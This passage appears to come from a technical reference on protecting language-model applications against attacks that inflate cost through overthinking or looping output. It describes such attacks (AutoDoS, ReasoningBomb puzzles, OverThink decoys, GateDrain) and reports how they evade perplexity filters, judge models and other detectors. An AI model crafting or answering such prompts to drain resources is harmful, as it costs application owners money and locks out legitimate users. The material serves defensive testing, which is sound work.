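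The simulation makes low caps look less harmful than they are, because its ordinary users ask only short factual questions. Replies to the competition maths problems in the same paper averaged nearly 12,000 tokens, so a 4,000-token cap would cut off many legitimate answers to hard problems. *ReasoningBomb* gives this as the reason providers often choose caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. An owner who separates simple questions from hard ones can apply the low cap only to the simple ones, where it does little harm.

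### Limits on accounts

A quota of 200 chat messages a day, like the hourly request limit discussed earlier, doesn't determine how much those messages cost. SC Media quotes OWASP making the same point about agent sessions, where each request stays within its own budget and triggers no rate limit, but many long sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

A dollar limit avoids this. A user who used up all three of the assistant's quotas with median-size requests would cost the owner about $7.80 a day. The average request is somewhat larger than the median, so $10 would be a reasonable daily limit per account. It would reduce the worst case from $47 to $10, and few ordinary users would notice it.

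The owner also needs a monthly limit. With a daily limit of $10, a customer who pays a flat $20 a month could still cost up to $300 in 30 days.

### The price of a total limit

Limits on individual accounts don't limit the total cost, because an attacker can open more accounts. With a limit of $10 a day per account, 1,000 free accounts could cost the owner $10,000 a day. Only a limit shared by all untrusted users caps their total cost, but it can also block legitimate users once it is reached.

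In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this in an image-recognition system. A small model on a user's device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attack changes images slightly so that the small model becomes uncertain. In the main experiment, the share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%, although the number of requests stayed the same. A chat application that passes difficult questions to a more expensive model has a similar structure.

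The defence counts only the requests that the small model passes to the cloud, since those are the expensive ones. Each identity may send a burst of five images and then 0.69 a second, or about 46 in the first minute. Together, 250 identities could send 11,600 in the first minute, more than five times what the cloud server can process in that time.

In a simulation of the cloud server, a limit per identity reduced the 99th-percentile wait for signed-in users from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds when hostile traffic came from 25 identities. When the same volume of traffic came from 250 identities, each stayed well below its limit, and the wait was 1,730 milliseconds, almost the same as with no defence.

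Reserving space for signed-in users and serving them first reduced their wait to 77 milliseconds. But the 99th percentile wait for all ordinary users remained at 1,600 milliseconds, because those who hadn't signed in were still waiting behind the attackers. Limiting everyone who hadn't signed in to a combined total of about 15 images a second reduced the 99th percentile to 85 milliseconds.

For users who hadn't signed in, the total limit also raised the refusal rate for legitimate requests from 2.8% to 52.1%. These users sent about 6 images a second to the cloud and the attackers sent 25, for a total of 31. A limit of 15 a second therefore refuses about half of the images, without distinguishing legitimate requests from attacks.

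Gu and colleagues also tried other total limits in shorter simulations. With a limit of 8 images a second, the system refused 74% of these legitimate requests. With a limit of 32, it refused 3%, but the combined wait rose to about 1,550 milliseconds because the limit was then higher than the demand.

A refusal in this system is milder than in most language-model applications, because the user still gets the small model's answer. The researchers estimate that the total limit lowered accuracy for all ordinary users from 89.5% to 85.5%. A chat application could similarly give untrusted users a cheaper model instead of an error message when the shared allowance runs low.

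Serving signed-in users first also works only if attackers can't sign in. The experiment excluded stolen credentials and floods from signed-in accounts, although most of the documented losses came from stolen access. If anyone can create a free account in a minute, the owner should treat free accounts as untrusted and give priority to customers with a payment record.

Suppose that free accounts on the three-path assistant ordinarily cost $300 a day and the owner sets a shared daily limit of $1,000. An attack that tries to spend another $1,700 would bring demand to $2,000, twice the limit. If the whole allowance became available at midnight, the attackers could use it up by early morning and lock out every free user for the rest of the day. Releasing it gradually, at about $42 an hour, would let some legitimate requests through all day. The owner should also divide the allowance between the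 paths, so that an attack on the research agent can't use up the money for chat.

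## Detecting runaway output and retesting the defences

An output cap limits what a reply can cost, but it applies equally to a useful answer and an endlessly repeated line. The document path in the earlier example has a limit of 12,000 tokens, so a reply that starts looping after 1,000 tokens still wastes 11,000, or 11 cents at the hypothetical price of $10 per million. Software that detected the loop and stopped the reply by token 2,000 would save 10 cents of that. An owner who trusts the detector can also set a higher cap, which cuts off fewer long but legitimate answers.

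Detectors also stop some ordinary replies by mistake, so their value depends on how common runaway replies are. Let r be the share of replies that run away, d the share of those that the detector catches, and s the saving from each catch. Let a be the share of ordinary replies it wrongly stops, and h the cost to the owner of each such mistake. Detection is worth having if

**r × d × s > (1 − r) × a × h**

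Suppose a detector catches 90% of runaway replies, saves 10 cents on each one it catches, and wrongly stops 0.3% of ordinary replies. If one reply in 5,000 runs away, the detector saves money overall only if each wrongly stopped reply costs the owner less than 0.6 cents. During an attack in which 2% of replies run away, that limit rises to about 61 cents. On a path where runaway replies are rare, it may therefore be best to have the detector only log the replies it flags, and to let it stop them once runaway output becomes common.

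Detectors also differ in whether they can catch overthinking, unbounded drift or both:

| What the software checks | Overthinking | Unbounded drift | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Obvious cases | Obvious cases | The prompt's text |
| Repetition in the reply | Rarely | Loops only | The reply's text during generation |
| Each account's past use | Yes, after a costly request | Yes, after a costly request | The owner's own server |
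| The model's attention | Yes | Yes | The model's internal values |
| Confidence in a trial answer | Yes, if the task has a short answer | Probably, if the task has a short answer | Control over generation, and token probabilities |

### Checking the prompt

The simplest input filter rejects prompts with high perplexity. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports typical scores for a small Llama model. Ordinary prompts scored about 15, strings from a gradient search about 5,100, and AutoDoS prompts 3.4. A perplexity filter would easily catch the gradient strings, but it would let AutoDoS prompts through because they are more predictable than ordinary ones.

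Another approach is to ask a language model whether a prompt looks like an attack. In the same paper's tests on three models, this caught every AutoDoS prompt. It caught none of the attacks that relied on poisoned training data, because the fault is in the attacked model and the prompt can look harmless. Asking the language model to judge the reply instead caught all the poisoning attacks but at most half of the AutoDoS ones.

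*ReasoningBomb* tested stricter combinations of detectors on the open model Qwen3-32B. The input detector combined a perplexity filter with GPT-4o's judgement, and the output detector had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the reply. The joint detector raised an alarm if either of the others did. *ReasoningBomb* reports that 99.8% of its puzzles evaded the input detector, 98.7% the output detector and 98.4% the joint detector. The joint detector caught every AutoDoS and Engorgio prompt, but only 10% of OverThink's decoys.

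The detectors in this test did poorly, but other kinds might do better. The replies averaged 19,698 tokens, and the output detector read only about the first tenth of each, possibly before anything had gone wrong. The input judge had to decide whether a prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning, and a short puzzle gives little sign of intent. The experiment did not test checking later in the reply or tracking each account's usage.

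Still, many owners would try a perplexity filter and a judge model first. Puzzles from the untrained generators passed the joint detector about as often, in 97% to 98% of cases. The detectors apparently can't distinguish a hostile puzzle from an ordinary hard question, and for a single request there may be no difference. An owner who doesn't want to pay for 20,000 tokens of reasoning on any puzzle needs a token cap.

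### Checking for repetition

A repetition check looks at the reply as the model writes it. One measure comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, who used it to label loops in their data. For runs of two, three and four tokens, it finds the most frequent run and calculates

**share = occurrences of that run / number of runs of that length in the reply**

It then divides each share by the average for ordinary replies. If one pair of tokens makes up 3% of all pairs in a reply and the average is 1%, the score is 3. The researchers counted a reply as a loop if its highest score was at least 2 and it reached the output cap.

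A live check runs before the output reaches the cap, so it needs a higher threshold or some other evidence, such as the same 50 tokens appearing 20 times in a row. Tables, program code and legal documents contain legitimate repetition, so the owner should include examples of them when choosing the threshold.

This kind of check misses most overthinking, because a model that keeps reconsidering an answer usually changes its wording. It also misses drift that never repeats, such as the babysitter example in *Chatter Attack*. With a hosted model, the application can check only the text it receives. If the provider hides the reasoning, the owner can't detect a loop there until the bill arrives. The owner should also test whether cancelling a request stops the charges.

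Some software forbids repetition altogether. On one small reasoning model, the researchers prevented any sequence of three tokens from occurring twice. The share of attack replies that looped fell from 56% to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 66.4% to 58.4%. Even with this ban, a reply can still run to the cap in different words. Stopping a reply after clear repetition is safer, since it leaves all other replies unchanged.

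### PD3F and the record of each account

The PD3F defence detects abnormal requests by the resources they use. After each request, it records the running time, peak memory, peak processor use, input length and output length. It then calculates how heavy the request was relative to the average ordinary request, and how similar its pattern of use was to that average. A value counts as abnormal if it lies far outside the range covering the middle half of past ordinary requests.

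Each user has a reputation score, which rises after normal requests and falls sharply after a request that is abnormal on both measures. The server takes requests from the highest-scoring users first. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their score, so nobody waits indefinitely.

The score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's next reply:

**L = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)**

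S is the user's current score, S₀ is the score of a new user, L_max is the output cap, and L_min is twice the average reply length. With an average of 300 tokens and a cap of 4,096, a user with half the starting score gets a limit of 2,348 tokens. Beyond that limit, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more and more probable, especially if the reply repeats itself.

PD3F measures the resources a request uses, so it can respond to both overthinking and drift, but only after the request has used those resources. A new account also starts with a full score. PD3F therefore also needs a shared limit on untrusted traffic, like the one described earlier for free accounts.

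The main experiment had ten ordinary users, each sending five requests, and a server that handled one request at a time. Under the AutoDoS attack, the server completed nearly 500% more ordinary requests per unit of time than when it served everyone in order of arrival. That comparison is weak because one long reply in such a queue delays everyone behind it. The gain was about 200% over a server that took one request from each user in turn. Turn-taking alone, which needs no detector, must therefore have at least doubled the number of ordinary requests served.

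Early termination matters too. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, processing all the requests took 18,758 seconds with PD3F and 67,943 without its early termination.

Zhang and colleagues report that at least 93% of the requests PD3F flagged were attacks, for every model and attack they tested. Their "false prediction rate" of at most 6.6% is the share of flagged requests that were ordinary. An owner needs to know the share of ordinary requests that get flagged, which can be very different. Suppose a detector flags every attack and 5% of ordinary requests. If half of all requests are attacks, about 5% of the flagged requests are ordinary, but if one request in 1,000 is an attack, about 98% of the flagged requests are ordinary.

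The effect on ordinary service was mixed. With no attack, five of the six models handled between 5% fewer and 24% more requests than a first-come, first-served queue. The large Llama model handled 40% fewer, although the paper describes performance as comparable.

Changes in accuracy on three sets of 100 questions ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 18. Much of this is probably chance, since a defence against long replies has no obvious way to improve accuracy on school maths by 18 points. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, all three models lost 4 or 5 points, which deserves a larger test. The experiments did not cover models that reason at length before answering.

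### RADAR and the model's attention

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* presents RADAR, a method intended to detect runaway output using signals from inside the model. It sorts replies into four states: a direct answer, useful reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Excessive reflection is close to what this reference calls overthinking, and persistent looping is the usual form of unbounded drift.

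RADAR tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the reply. It also compares which words get that attention in each:

**similarity = 1 − ½ Σᵥ |q_P(v) − q_G(v)|**

The sum covers tokens that appear in both the prompt and the reply. q_P(v) is token v's share of the attention that goes to the prompt, and q_G(v) is its share of the attention that goes to the reply. On one model, the average similarity was 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, but 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. A small classifier combines the similarity with the trend in the first measure and the length of the reply so far.

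If the classifier gives more than a 50% probability to one of the two harmful states, RADAR adjusts the attention in some of the model's layers towards the pattern in ordinary replies, and the model continues its reply.

Across five reasoning models, the classifier chose the right state 89.8% of the time. In successful attacks, the warning often came well before the repetition:

| Attack | Repetition begins (token) | Warning at 50% confidence | Warning at 90% confidence |
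|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 994 | 75 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 2,461 |
| Problems with a missing fact | 4,447 | 450 | 1,599 |

In practice, RADAR would often act later than these averages, because it checks only when the prompt and reply together reach 256 tokens and then each time that total doubles.

When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four states to harmful and harmless, accuracy at the 50% threshold ranged from 75% to 91%, depending on the model. They don't give a separate false-alarm rate, and these figures count both false alarms and missed attacks as errors. This accuracy is good enough to justify a mild response, but an owner who cancelled replies on this evidence might cancel many good ones.

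What counts as a false alarm is also debatable. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the Recur attack never succeeded by the researchers' criterion, yet RADAR classified every reply to it as excessive reflection. In one example, the model reached the right answer, then kept generating reasons to doubt it and stopped on its own after 2,583 tokens. A warning there seems correct for a detector meant to save money but a false alarm for one meant to find attacks.

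Adjusting the attention reduced the average share of attack replies that looped from 37.0% to 27.2%, so most of the loops remained. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Qwen3.6-27B had the largest rise, 10.4 points, but the reported percentages fit a test of about 125 questions per model, which would make that gain 13 questions. On the one model where the researchers compared several defences, AUSteer, which adjusts other internal values, left 37% of attack replies looping with no loss of accuracy, slightly better than RADAR's 40%.

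RADAR needs access to attention values, so nobody can use it on a hosted commercial model. Fast serving software usually computes attention without storing all the values, so an owner who hosts a model should measure how much RADAR slows it down.

### Stopping rules with a known error rate

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for stopping a model's reasoning from the errors its owner is willing to accept. The software pauses at each paragraph break in the reasoning and measures the model's confidence in the answer it would give at that point. To limit overthinking, the software ends the reasoning once confidence reaches an upper threshold.

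A lower threshold ends reasoning that isn't getting anywhere. It rises as the model uses up its budget of B tokens:

**threshold after ω tokens = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))**

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, s sets where it is halfway between them, and c sets how steeply it rises. With l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5, c = 0.0005 and a budget of 16,000 tokens, the model needs a confidence of about 11% to continue past 4,000 tokens, 45% past 8,000 and 79% past 12,000. A drifting reply should fail this test because nothing would make its confidence keep rising, but the paper didn't try the test on attacks.

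The software chooses the thresholds with a set of questions whose answers are known. It estimates the error each setting would cause and adds a margin because the set is small, so that

**P(true error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ**

With ε at 5% and δ at 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets would give thresholds that keep the error within 5%. In 40 trials with 50 calibration questions each, the error generally stayed within the targets, but it often exceeded them when the margin was left out.

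The paper's error measure for the lower threshold can understate how often users lose a right answer. If the software stops a run with ten steps left and the model would have had the right answer only at the last step, the paper counts an error of 0.1, even though the user has lost that answer. If the answer typically appears halfway through the remaining steps, a 5% error target allows the software to stop too early on up to 10% of questions.

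The savings depend on how many questions the model can't solve. When it could solve three-quarters of them, most of the savings came from the upper threshold. When at least half were too hard for the model, confidence never reached the upper threshold in many runs, and those runs used the whole budget unless the lower threshold stopped them.

The guarantee also holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. Wang and colleagues found that the lower threshold became less reliable when calibration questions needed shorter reasoning than the test questions, which might happen after a new feature attracts harder requests. The guarantee limits mistakes on ordinary questions but does not ensure that the software will stop a hostile one. The experiments covered only maths and science problems with short answers, so the method is little help with essays or most agent work.

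*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) describes a related method, Tail-CRC, for models that answer under a hard token budget. It uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to show or withhold the answer, with a target for the rate of wrong answers shown. It could help in applications with a low token cap where no answer is better than a rushed one.

### Attackers who adapt

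A detector that catches past attacks may fail against an attacker who knows it is there. Gu and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 survey that nobody had tested the defences they reviewed against an attacker who tries to cause delay by adapting to them.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the survey itself describes one such test. In the GateDrain work on image recognition, researchers tried 12 ways of cleaning up images before passing them to the small model, including compression and blurring. Gu and colleagues report that the attack defeated all 12 once it took the cleaning into account, and the system again sent at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the expensive model.

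One result on images makes success against old attacks weak evidence that a detector works, though it doesn't show that text detectors would fail as badly. RADAR, which appeared in the same month as the survey, was tested on existing attacks that nobody had adapted to it. PD3F's tests have the same limitation, and *Conformal Thinking* didn't test against an attacker. The *ReasoningBomb* result is worrying because its generator was trained without the detectors' verdicts, and an attacker who could use them would have an advantage.

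Hard limits don't have this problem, since they hold however the attacker adapts. An owner should therefore set caps and shared spending limits low enough to be affordable even with every detector switched off.

### Retesting

After adding a limit or a detector, the tester should replay every stored finding on the staging copy. Inputs that caused trouble only some of the time need enough runs to show that the change worked. If an input used to reach the cap in 20% of runs, 13 clean runs in a row would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time even if the change had no effect, so the tester needs at least 14 to bring that chance below 5%. It also helps to replay the worst inputs with the new defence switched off. If they no longer cause trouble, something else has changed, and the tester can't use the replay to judge the defence.

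The tester then runs a new search with all the limits and detectors switched on, using at least as many queries as the original. The score should be the tokens or money the owner pays for before the software ends the request, so that the search measures the defended system as a whole. The result is a fair test of a detector only if the tester had a real chance to find its weak points. Low caps make the search cheap. If chat responses are limited to 1,500 tokens, the output from 1,000 queries costs at most $15.

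The tester also has to measure how many ordinary requests the defence stops. The best way to do this is to run the detector on ordinary traffic without letting it act, so that every reply finishes and the tester can see whether stopping it would have been a mistake. If the detector flags none of 1,000 independent requests, the earlier bound of 0.3% applies. The sample should include code, tables, long documents and every language the application supports, with separate results for each, because a repetition check could work well on conversation but cut off many valid tables.

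How much to repeat depends on what changes:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Everything, including the search and the calibration of detectors |
| New standing instructions | Stored findings, the fixed set of plain prompts and ordinary requests on that path |
| New or altered tool | That tool's fixtures, and complete agent runs |
| New price | No model runs, but new dollar limits and a new ranking of findings |
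| New limit or detector | Stored findings, ordinary requests and the search |

A new model needs the most work because the list of expensive prompts and the confidence thresholds don't reliably carry over from the old one. Wang and colleagues found that the threshold for a given error rate varies greatly with the model, the task and how confidence is measured.

Sending ten ordinary prompts with known reply lengths every day would reveal many unannounced changes to the model behind an alias. At 300 tokens a reply, this would cost 3 cents a day.

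### What to watch in production

The owner should record token use separately for each path, counting input, reasoning and visible output, and follow at least these figures:

- the median and the 99th percentile per request
- the share of requests that reach the cap
- the share that each detector stops
- the number of model and tool calls per agent run
- the cost of the most expensive accounts, and of all untrusted accounts together
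- how long ordinary users wait for the first token

The 99th percentile shows gradual growth, for example after somebody lengthens the standing instructions, but it is poor at detecting a small attack. If hostile requests make up 0.5% of traffic, the 99th percentile may hardly move, even though the share of requests that reach the cap could double from 0.5% to 1%.

To set an alarm on the share of requests that reach the cap, the owner needs to know how much that share normally varies. Suppose chat handles 4,000 requests an hour and 0.8% of them usually reach the cap. That is 32 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 if the requests are independent, so 50 or more in an hour would be unusual. But real requests come in bursts, as when a whole class uploads the same assignment, so a few weeks of hourly records give a better threshold than this calculation.

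When a detector stops more replies than usual, the cause may be an attack or a faulty tool, or the detector may no longer suit the model. Somebody should read a sample of those replies to find out which. Any input newly found to cause runaway output belongs in the archive of findings, so that the next retest includes it.
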